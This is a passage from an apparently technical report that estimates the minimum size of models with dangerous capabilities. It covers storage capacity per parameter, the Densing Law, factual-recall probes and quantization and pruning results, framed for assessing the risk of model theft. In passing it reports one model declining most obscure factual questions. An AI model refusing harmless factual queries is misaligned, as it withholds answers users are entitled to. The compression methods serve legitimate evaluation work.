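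The number of bits a model stores per parameter also depends on how long it trains. The model that Tan and colleagues trained held 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The gains were shrinking but had not stopped. They also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Three adapters of almost the same size stored between 2.0 and 3.1 bits per parameter, depending on where in the network they were placed.

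The low figure from Song and Ye probably has several causes. They were studying when models memorize answers and when they learn the underlying rule, and their training settings discourage memorization. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps pulling the weights toward zero. Song and Ye set weight decay to 50 times the highest value in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments. Their models were also tiny, and they counted only the information in each example's label, though the network also had to tell the random inputs apart. No experiment has separated the effects of these causes. The figure is best read as what this setup achieved, and Song and Ye say that it is not an upper limit for the design.

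All of these figures may understate a model's true capacity because, as Morris and colleagues note about their own measurements, ordinary training may not find the best possible setting of the weights. A minimum size calculated from a measured capacity is therefore an estimate, and a better training method could fit the same information into a smaller model. Only the counting bound, which assumes that every bit of every weight is used, gives a size below which a model cannot store the information.

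Still, the measurements agree fairly well for models that had plenty of training and few obstacles to memorizing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the evidence as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower figure is the better choice for facts that a model can use to answer questions, because it comes from a test of that ability.

### A worked example: ten million facts

Suppose a capability requires 10 million independent facts, each worth 30 bits. Thirty bits can pick out one value from about a billion, so these are detailed facts. Together they take up 300 million bits, or 37.5 megabytes. If the facts are incompressible, no smaller file can hold them all.

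At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts takes about 150 million parameters, which take up 300 megabytes at 16 bits each or 150 megabytes at 8 bits. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the assumed capacity.

| Bits stored per parameter | Where the figure comes from | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Absolute limit for 16-bit weights | 19 million |
| 3.6 | Random tokens | 83 million |
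| 2 | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 150 million |
| 1 | Biographies, 100 exposures | 300 million |
| 0.785 | Random labels | 380 million |
| 0.05 | Biographies, 100 exposures, mixed with junk | 6 billion |

The last row comes from an experiment in which seven-eighths of the training text was junk that described a huge number of other invented people, each of whom came up too rarely to learn. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage cut the loss to a factor of two, which would lower the requirement to 600 million parameters. The 6 billion figure therefore applies to careless training and is not a minimum, since a developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing the training text carefully.

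Ten million detailed facts is probably a generous allowance for one specialist field. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or at most about 0.7 bits per word. They did not measure the number of bits but judged it themselves. At that rate, the 300 million bits needed for 10 million facts would fill roughly 4,400 books of 100,000 words each, and few specialists have read that much about their field.

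Even so, 150 million parameters is only half a percent of the size of the 30-billion-parameter example model, and less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model that recognized the FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's test. If the true number of facts were ten times higher, the estimate would rise to 1.5 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. The facts of one specialist field therefore set only a weak lower bound on the size of a dangerous model.

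The minimum size is much larger for a model that has to know everything. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with about a trillion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks is only 7 billion. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different collections of facts and assume different amounts of training, but they show how uncertain we are about the number of bits in a body of real knowledge.

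The bound covers everything the system uses, but someone who already has a public model needs to add only what that model lacks. Tan and colleagues calculate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of incompressible data. An assessor estimating how much data would have to leave a secure system therefore needs to know how much of the knowledge is already public.

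### Skills and the limits of training

Counting facts gives almost no information about the space that skills need. The bound is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sets of facts a model might have to store. A skill such as long division is the same for everyone, so there is only one possibility to count, and the bound is log₂(1), or zero bits. The skill surely takes up some space, but the minimum is its Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute.

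Two models can also store the same amount of information but differ in what they can do with it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) studied looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. They outperformed ordinary models with the same number of parameters but still stored only about 2 bits per parameter on a version of the biography test, so their advantage came from extra computation.

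Song and Ye's main experiment shows that a model can learn a skill instead of storing answers. They trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime, like the hours on a clock. With the prime 113, there are 12,656 possible questions, and the models trained on half of them. Storing the answers to that half would take about 43,000 bits, which should require about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. Slightly smaller models got nearly all the answers right, including those to the half they had never seen. Memorizing the first half would not have helped with the second, so they must have learned something close to the rule.

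Yet these models were still far larger than the task requires. The Python expression `a*pow(b,-1,113)%113` answers every question in about 20 characters, or 160 bits. A network of 55,000 parameters at 32 bits each takes up about 1.8 million bits, some 11,000 times as much. The expression's size leaves out the arithmetic built into Python, but the network's size also leaves out the large software library it relies on.

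Training does much better when there is no rule to find. Garcia and colleagues compared networks that learned facts through training with networks they constructed from formulas to store the same kind of facts. The trained networks stored four to eight times as many facts for their size as the best constructed ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's 8-bit models reached a quarter of the absolute limit. Together, these results suggest that better training could shrink the space needed for incompressible facts by perhaps a factor of four at most at that precision.

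No comparable limit exists for skills. A short program can do division because mathematicians worked out the rule long ago, but nobody has written a short program that finds unknown flaws in software as well as the best models do. A program thousands of times smaller than any current model may be able to do this, or the skill may depend on so many special cases that no program for it can be much smaller than current models.

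## Separating skills from stored facts

Nobody can calculate the size of the smallest program that has a given skill, but the history of released models offers indirect evidence. Over the past three years, developers have made models of a fixed size far better at mathematics, coding and science questions, but little or no better at recalling obscure facts. A dangerous capability that is mostly skill will therefore probably fit into smaller and smaller models, while one that depends on many stored facts may not.

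### Capability density and the Densing Law

Capability density measures how much performance a developer has fitted into each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define it as the size a reference model would need to match a model's performance, divided by that model's actual size:

ρ = N̂(S) / N

N is the model's parameter count, S is its test score, and N̂(S) is the number of parameters the reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

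Training a reference model of every size would cost too much, so Xiao and colleagues estimated N̂ from a few small ones. They trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to about 800 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which here measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to the test questions, including the reasoning steps:

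L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

Most of these models were too weak to beat guessing on the tests themselves. To connect loss with scores, the team turned to stronger models with up to tens of billions of parameters and fitted an S-shaped curve. Given a new model's score, they read the matching loss off that curve and solve the formula for N, with D fixed at 1 trillion training tokens:

N̂ = ((L − bD^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

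They applied this method to 29 open-weight models, using five tests: MMLU, one set each of logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems, and two sets of programming tasks. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By late 2024, the densest models had reached about 3, which the team attributes largely to more and better training text. The highest density at each date grew exponentially, a pattern called the Densing Law. It followed ln(ρ_max) = At + B, with t in days and A about 0.0073, so the maximum density doubled about every 95 days.

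*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a longer version in November 2025. It covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year. A result that needs 30 billion parameters today would need 2.8 billion in a year and 24 million in three years. The trend cannot last that long for a task that relies on many facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 24 million parameters holds about 48 million bits, roughly a sixth of what ten million detailed facts require.

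The doubling time is also uncertain because, as Xiao and colleagues note, it depends on the choice of tests and reference models. On MMLU alone, they found that density grew about 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT than before it. Some developers train on material that resembles the test questions, which inflates their models' scores. The method also extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the loss formula. Google's Gemma 2 9B, with a density of about 3, has an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest of those models. As L approaches bD^(−β), N̂ grows without limit, so for strong models a small error in the loss causes a large error in the density.

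Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) also object, in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, that density may rise simply because developers use more compute to train small models. This doesn't affect the risk of theft, because a small file is easy to copy however much compute went into training it. But it makes the Densing Law only weak evidence of whether the compute needed to train a model with a given capability is falling.

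### A test of facts that a model cannot work out

Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI (a different Li from Allen-Zhu's co-author) designed a test meant to measure only stored facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes the test, which has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but about 82% of its suggestions were easy even when the prompt asked for hard ones, since a model cannot write questions about facts it does not know. Li therefore took most of the harder questions from outside records. Wikidata supplied 557, mostly about the founding dates and locations of places and institutions. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author. The remaining 97 came from hand-written and older sets. Li left out any question whose answer follows from a rule, because a model could work it out.

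The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. A question's tier depends on the smallest of six "landmark" models that answered it correctly.

| Tier | Smallest landmark that knew the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? |
| 3 | 32 billion | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
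| 4 | 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unpublished) | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In which country is the mountain Tadekho Hill? |

A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers. After removing 89 questions with ambiguous names or wrong answers, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N in billions, the line is:

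score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. The line gives about 48% for the 30-billion-parameter example model and 72% for the one with 1 trillion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

Li made that fit closer by dropping questions that a smaller landmark model answered and a larger one missed. But scores on SimpleQA, an OpenAI factual test that did not use these landmarks, follow model size almost as closely, though that comparison covers only ten models.

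A mixture of experts' score depends mainly on its total parameters. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B have the same number of active parameters, but Kimi K2 has far more total parameters and scored 69%, compared with 47% for Qwen3-32B. Across 41 mixtures of experts, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this gap is partly an artifact, because most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, which is too narrow a range to explain much variation. They still agree with the conclusion. In their comparisons, a mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters knew about as much as a dense model of that size, and more than a dense model with 37 billion.

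### Change over time at a fixed size

If the Densing Law applied to facts, newer models would know more than older ones of the same size. Doubling the density every 3.5 months would be like making each model about 1.22 times as large every month (2^(1/3.5)). On Li's test, that should add about 1.3 points a month, or 15 points a year.

Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33). This rise is a tenth of the predicted gain and could be due to chance.

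Sturb and LawrenceC checked an earlier version of the result by allowing for differences between developers and between model families, removing the landmark models, and changing the scoring. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every check. They object to Li's statement that the result falsifies the Densing Law, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of rare facts.

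Li made the same comparison for four well-known tests, using developers' published scores. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Models compared | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's test | 93 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |

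The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster scores have risen. On GPQA Diamond, scores for models of a given size rose about 24 points in a year. Some of that gain may come from longer answers rather than denser models, because many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which takes far more computation per question. Extra reasoning helps much less with recalling stored facts. It raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 models that Li tested with and without it.

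"No significant gain" is also a weaker finding than "no gain". If a test score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in size and by c points a month at a fixed size, then the size needed for a given score halves every T months:

T = 0.301 × b / c

On Li's test, b is about 14.5 when the fit includes release dates, so a gain of 0.13 points a month means that the necessary size halves every 33 months. At 0.33 points a month, the top of the confidence interval, it halves every 13 months. The data therefore rule out a halving every 3.5 months but are compatible with anything from no shrinkage to a halving about once a year. When Li left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the gain rose to 0.20 points a month and came close to statistical significance.

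### Why "has not shrunk" does not mean "cannot shrink"

Li concludes that factual capacity "does not compress". In one sense that must be true, since no file can hold more information than its size in bits allows. But this limit explains the flat trend only if today's models are close to it, and they appear to be far from it.

Even at a generous 30 bits each, the answers to the 1,311 test questions that Li kept total about 39,000 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 20,000 parameters could hold them. A developer who wanted a small model to pass could add the answers to its training text, and the model would score far above the line. The test measures size only because its questions represent a huge number of similar facts that nobody taught the model on purpose.

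Real models also store much less knowledge than their capacity would allow. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could store everything in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. Gemma 4 31B is more than four times that size, yet it answered only 13% of the tier 5 questions, many of which have answers on Wikipedia. Its capacity may have been used for other things, or each of these facts may have appeared too rarely in its training data for it to learn them.

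There is good evidence that repetition helps models learn facts. For 78 of the Wikidata questions, Li found that the share of models that knew the answer had a correlation of 0.77 with page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Models knew the founding years of journals more often than the journals' fame would suggest, and those of towns less often. Li's explanation is that other documents keep repeating details about a journal, whereas a town's founding date may appear in one paragraph of one article.

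General-purpose developers have little reason to change this. As one reader of *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* commented, training a model on very rare facts may not be worth the money. Someone building a model for a single dangerous purpose would have different priorities and could repeat one field's facts in training as often as necessary. The flat trend comes from developers who weren't trying to change it, so it is poor evidence about what a determined specialist could do.

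Refusals also complicate the results, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that does not know. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on Li's test, but its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51%. Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the tier 5 questions and the older model declined 15%, so most of the drop probably reflects caution rather than lost knowledge. If newer open-weight models have also become more cautious, the flat trend could hide a real gain. The first version of Li's study provides a partial check. It deducted a point for each wrong answer but nothing for a refusal, which favors cautious models, and it also found no gain over time. Refusals are therefore unlikely to hide a gain as large as the Densing Law predicts.

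Models of the same size also differ widely in how much they know. When Li estimated models' sizes from their scores, the 90% prediction interval extended by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. A score of 48% gives an estimate of 30 billion parameters, with an interval from about 9 to 96 billion. Refusals and noise explain some of this spread, and differences in training presumably explain much of the rest. Li's line describes the average model of each size, but a minimum size depends on the most knowledgeable one. The Densing Law tracks the densest model at each date, so its trend is not quite comparable with Li's.

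This uncertainty also limits how well factual recall can be used to estimate the size of the models with the strongest hacking results, whose developers do not publish parameter counts. The first version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code had raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said otherwise, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they present as a sign of unreliability and not as the true size. Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models", and added that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, with no outside review. The July 2026 revision gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

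### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed separating skills from facts as far as possible. His "cognitive core" would be a small model that reasons well, stores few facts and looks up the rest. Suggested sizes range from about a billion to a few billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter core would take up 2 gigabytes.

Karpathy argues that today's models are large because of how developers train them. Predicting internet text rewards a model for memorizing it, including details that nobody will ever need. The same text also contains the examples of good thinking that models learn from, mixed in with facts. Developers therefore have to build large models first and use them to rewrite the internet text into cleaner training text, with each generation of models improving the text for the next. On this view, a model as small as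 GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, could be very capable if its training text were ideal. It might score slightly lower on MMLU because it would not have memorized every chemistry fact.

Microsoft's Phi-3-mini shows that a model's performance on academic tests can be somewhat independent of its knowledge of rare facts. With 3.8 billion parameters, it passed the same MMLU mark as PaLM, but it scored only 29% on Li's test, about what the fitted line gives for a model with 2 billion parameters. SmolLM2-360M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as Phi-3-mini, scored 28%.

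In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke likes the idea but doubts that a model can reason without knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it more widely only after a lot of practice. If models learn the same way, removing the examples may remove the technique too. Reasoning itself may also need many parameters. Goedecke cites Anthropic research that found larger models form broader concepts. Asked about dogs, a small model may use only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also has patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such concepts and they do not fit into a small model, a strong cognitive core may be impossible.

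A small core that could carry out an attack would be dangerous even if a better model existed elsewhere. The further objection that people will always prefer a larger, smarter model to a small one that is merely good enough is about demand, and has little bearing on minimum size.

The measurements so far do not settle the dispute. At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose quickly while recall of rare facts stayed about level, so models can gain skill without gaining facts. But because the models did not lose facts either, the trend does not show whether their skills would survive without most of their knowledge, as they would have to in a cognitive core.

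Reasoning may also require only a modest amount of knowledge. Reasoning about software, for example, does not require knowing when towns were founded. If it requires ten million detailed facts and worked examples, storing them would take about 150 million parameters, or 15% of a billion-parameter core. Goedecke's first doubt rules out a core of that size only if reasoning depends on far more background knowledge than this. The doubt about broad concepts is harder to answer because nobody knows how to measure the number of bits needed to store a concept.

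### Dividing a capability into facts and skills

An assessor can start with the written definition of the task and list what a human expert would need to know and be able to do. The assessor then chooses a kind of estimate to suit each item. The table shows this method applied to finding an unknown flaw in a large codebase.

| Part of the capability | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model can look up | Which versions of a library have a known flaw | No storage, if the definition allows search |
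| Facts the model must store | The same list, if the model has to work offline | The number of bits, as a lower bound on the file |
| Background concepts | How computers handle very large numbers | No separate figure; count them with the skills |
| Skills | Following a piece of input through the program | The smallest model shown to have them, and the date |

Background concepts belong with the skills because a model cannot always look them up. For example, a model that had never learned how computers handle very large numbers would have no reason to look this up, so it would probably miss the OpenBSD flaw.

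An assessor should use the number of bits in the facts a model must store to estimate how many parameters it needs for them, rather than use Li's line, which reflects general-purpose training.

When it is unclear whether an ability depends more on skills or on stored facts, past test results can help. Suppose that scores on a test of a dangerous ability rise by 12 points for each tenfold increase in model size, and by 1 point a month at a fixed size. The formula for T then gives a halving time of 3.6 months, which is typical of a skill. If scores at a fixed size rise by only 0.1 points a month, the halving time is 36 months, and the ability probably depends heavily on stored facts. For a fair comparison, the assessor must remove the models' safeguards and give them all the same token limit. Otherwise, a change in refusals or answer length could look like a change in density.

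No one appears to have proven a useful lower bound on how large a model must be to have the skills. The counting bound for skills is zero, and the Densing Law describes a trend but doesn't include an endpoint.

Mathematics also limits how large a lower bound anyone could prove. In the 1970s, Chaitin showed that for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length L such that no one can use them to prove that a particular string needs a program longer than L. The same reasoning extends to any skill that a program can test, if running time is unlimited. L depends on the length of the axioms, and those of ordinary mathematics fit on about a page, so the largest lower bound anyone could prove from them this way is tiny compared with a language model. The theorem no longer applies when running time is limited, but a proof would still have to rule out every short program, including kinds that nobody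 has thought of.

The lower bound on a skill should therefore be listed as zero. The demonstrated size beside it needs a date, because the size can become outdated within months. If the skill followed the Densing Law, a demonstrated size of 30 billion parameters would fall to about 9 billion within six months.

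## Judging how far a finished model can be compressed

Anyone with a finished model can shrink its file by rounding the weights or deleting some of them, which costs far less than training a new model. If the compressed file still passes the assessor's test, its size becomes the new demonstrated size.

### Rounding a handful of weights

Suppose a small part of a model consists of the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.04, −0.70 and 0.44. To store them in 4 bits each, a program replaces every weight with a whole number from −7 to 7. It divides the largest weight, ignoring minus signs, by 7 to get a scale of 0.10, then divides each weight by that scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. The file holds the whole numbers and the scale. When the computer runs the model, it multiplies each whole number by the scale, so 0.31 comes back as 3 × 0.10 = 0.30.

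Ternary quantization allows only the values −1, 0 and 1. In this simple scheme, the scale is 0.70 and three of the five weights become zero.

| Original weight | 4-bit number | Restored | Error | Ternary number | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 | −1 | −0.70 | 0 |
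| 0.44 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The average error is 0.022 at 4 bits and 0.146 when each weight is limited to three values, almost seven times as much. Rounding can change a weight by up to half the scale, and each bit removed at least doubles the scale.

One large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight in its group. If the group also contained a weight of 2.8, the 4-bit scale would be 0.40, and −0.12 would become zero. Quantization programs therefore give each small group of weights, often 128, its own scale. A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight. A ternary value carries log₂(3), or about 1.585 bits, so each ternary weight takes about 1.71 bits in total.

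Many programs also keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, so a file's label can understate its average number of bits per weight. Prism-ml's model card *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf* gives the true averages for two common files of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. The "4-bit" file uses 5.2 bits per weight and the "2-bit" file uses 2.8. The 30-billion-parameter example model would take up 7.5 gigabytes at 2 bits per weight, but 10.5 gigabytes at 2.8. An assessor can find the true average by dividing the file's size in bits by the number of parameters.

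### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. Simple versions take minutes. More careful ones run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and choose the rounding that changes each layer's output least.

Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the model learns, but its arithmetic still uses high precision, so it doesn't speed up training. Low-precision training also rounds activations, the numbers that pass between layers, so it can use faster arithmetic.

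Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and measured how much the loss rose when they quantized them afterwards. They fitted this formula to the increase:

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits per weight after rounding. C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Because a and b are similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor.

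The formula implies that models trained for longer lose more when quantized. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such models store more information in their weights, so the same rounding destroys more of it. Beyond some amount of text, further training would make the quantized model worse. If this held in general, small models would compress badly, because developers train them on the most text per parameter.

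In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that the training schedule explains most of this effect. They quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of public models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantization stayed roughly level through trillions of tokens, then jumped near the end, when the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

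They also repeated part of the earlier experiment. With the original schedule, the damage grew with the amount of training text. With a schedule that held the learning rate constant until near the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed level in a 160-million-parameter model. Longer training may still do some harm, but the number of tokens per parameter is a poor guide to how well a particular model will compress.

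For low-precision training, Kumar and colleagues treated lost precision as a loss of parameters. When only the weights are rounded, to P bits, a model with N parameters behaves like a full-precision model with N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)) parameters, where γ is another fitted constant. They estimated that the best training precision is 7 to 8 bits, whatever the budget. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, found a better fit by adding an error that more parameters or text cannot remove. This error matters more as a larger budget shrinks the others, so their formula predicts that the best precision rises with the budget. Of the two published 4-bit recipes they compared, the better one still raised the loss of a 430-million-parameter model by about 1% over 16-bit training.

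Both formulas give the precision that makes the best use of training computation. This doesn't set a minimum file size, because someone who cares only about size might accept lower precision. The formulas are also based on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and they predict loss, which can barely change while a model loses a particular ability.

### Results from 1 to 4 bits

Careful rounding to 4 bits barely reduces the performance of a model with about 30 billion parameters. In *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, written for the company Quesma, Migdał tested compressed files of one such model on 120 competition mathematics problems. The full model solved 70.8%, and every file at 4 bits or more scored about the same. Scores for the "3-bit" files varied widely. A 13.8-gigabyte file solved 73.3%, while a 12.6-gigabyte file solved only 54.2%.

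Kullback–Leibler divergence predicted the score better than size did. It measures how far the compressed model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. Files with a divergence below 0.05 scored close to the original, and all those above 0.08 scored worse.

A newer model withstood compression about as well on longer tasks. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał tested versions of the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that a model carries out by running commands on a computer. A 17-gigabyte "4-bit" version matched the 55-gigabyte original. A 10.7-gigabyte "2-bit" version did worse but still scored about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

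The smallest version, a 6.2-gigabyte file labeled "1-bit", scored below random guessing on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Its most likely next token matched the original's about 72% of the time. At that rate, in 8,000 tokens of reasoning, roughly what the full model needed for its best results, the two would choose differently more than 2,000 times. Letting the compressed model reason for longer lowered its score further, because it more often ran out of tokens before answering.

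That collapse doesn't set a limit for files of this size. prism-ml, which makes heavily compressed models, has produced two even smaller versions of Qwen3.6 27B. The table gives prism-ml's own measurements, averaged over 15 tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills.

| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | Bits per weight | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 54 GB | 85.1 |
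| Common "4-bit" file | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 85.0 |
| Common "2-bit" file | 2.8 | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |
| prism-ml's ternary version | 1.71 | 5.9 GB | 80.5 |
| prism-ml's 1-bit version | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |

The ternary version is 7.2 gigabytes in its current format, which stores each three-way value in 2 bits. If it were packed into 5.9 gigabytes, it would use slightly fewer bits per weight than the file that scored below chance. This comparison is rough because the two files come from different base models and were scored on different tests. Within the table, though, a smaller file scores almost eight points higher than a larger one made from the same model.

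Calibration data alone can determine whether a compressed model works. In *Attend to Your Own Thoughts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made ternary versions of Qwen3-4B with the same method but four kinds of calibration text. With ordinary web text, the model scored at or near zero on most of five mathematics and coding tests. With questions and answers from those fields, it averaged 17%, and adding reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek R1 raised this to 20%. With the model's own reasoning, it averaged 46%, compared with about 73% before compression. An assessor who saw only the web-text result might have concluded that a model this size cannot reason with ternary weights.

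Heavy compression also isn't always the best use of a given number of bytes. The ternary version of Qwen3-32B takes up 6 to 7 gigabytes, and the uncompressed Qwen3-4B takes up 8, but Qwen3-4B scored higher on all five tests, by 0.8 to 11.6 points. A model with fewer parameters at moderate precision may therefore give a lower demonstrated size than a larger one at very low precision, so an assessor needs to check both.

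Compression damages small models more. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked models from 13 families to define 429 rare words and use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with more than about 3 billion parameters mostly kept their ability to define the words. In models with fewer than 2 billion, the number of correct definitions fell by between 20% and 67%, although most could still put the word into a sentence. One of these smaller models treated "dirge" as a misspelling of "dire", then wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". At 4 bits, one common format did no measurable harm to any model with at least 1 billion parameters.

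### Removing weights, layers and experts

Pruning individual weights means setting some of them to zero, usually those with the least effect on the output. The saving in storage is smaller than it sounds, because the file must also record which weights remain. If a fraction s of the weights is zero and the rest use b bits, the average is at least:

(1 − s) × b + H(s)

H(s) is the uncertainty formula used earlier for right and wrong answers. It equals 1 bit when half the weights are zero in no particular pattern. Pruning half the weights therefore reduces storage per original weight from 16 bits to 9 in a 16-bit model, but only from 4 bits to 3 in a 4-bit model.

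To save space, the software must also use a format that leaves out the zeros. *UNICOMP*, a comparison by von Rad, Cao and Geiger presented at EMNLP 2026, reports that the file for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 15 gigabytes after half the weights were zeroed. Quantizing the same model to 4 bits reduced the file to 5.4 gigabytes and did much less damage. An earlier comparison, cited by Singh and colleagues, tested models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered accuracy by at most 5.6%, while removing 75% of the weights lowered it by up to 48%. If the remaining weights are stored at 16 bits, removing 75% saves slightly less storage than quantizing to 4 bits.

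Removing whole layers leaves no gaps to record and makes the model faster, but it reduces the number of successive steps the model can apply to each token. Von Rad and colleagues tested two 4-billion-parameter models that Nvidia had made from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained on the original's outputs. One had half the layers, and the other had all of them but each was narrower. The shallow model kept 47% of the original's reasoning score and the narrow one kept 61%, although both kept more than 90% of its knowledge score.

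Removing whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model reduces storage but not the computation per token, because the router still picks the same number from those that remain. The saving would be large for the 1-trillion-parameter example model, since almost all its parameters belong to experts. If no experts are removed, a mixture of experts saves computation but no storage. If the router picks 8 of 384 experts in a layer evenly and at random for each token, a given expert has a 12% chance of being unused after 100 tokens and almost no chance after 500, so a text of ordinary length needs nearly all of them.

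Routers don't use all experts equally, and some experts may rarely matter for a narrow task. Someone who wants one dangerous skill could discard those and keep the rest. In an extreme 2026 case, a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts was pruned to a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters. That model needed retraining afterward, so the case doesn't show how much a finished model can lose without retraining.

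Mixtures of experts may also be harder to quantize than dense models, and von Rad and colleagues suggest that current methods suit them poorly. Wang and colleagues made a ternary version of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, a mixture of experts with 235 billion parameters. It scored below the ternary 32-billion-parameter dense model on all five tests, though before compression it had scored at least as high on each. Better methods may close this gap, so an assessor shouldn't assume it will last.

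### Whether facts or reasoning go first

Two of the 2026 comparisons seem to conflict on which abilities compression damages. Von Rad and colleagues found that compression mostly preserved knowledge but harmed reasoning. The table shows part of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of the original model's scores.

| Compression | Knowledge score kept | Reasoning score kept |
|---|---|---|
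| 4-bit rounding (AWQ method) | 99.8% | 87% |
| 4-bit rounding (GPTQ method) | 99.9% | 81% |
| Half the weights removed (SparseGPT method) | 86% | 48% |
| Half the weights removed (Wanda method) | 84% | 40% |

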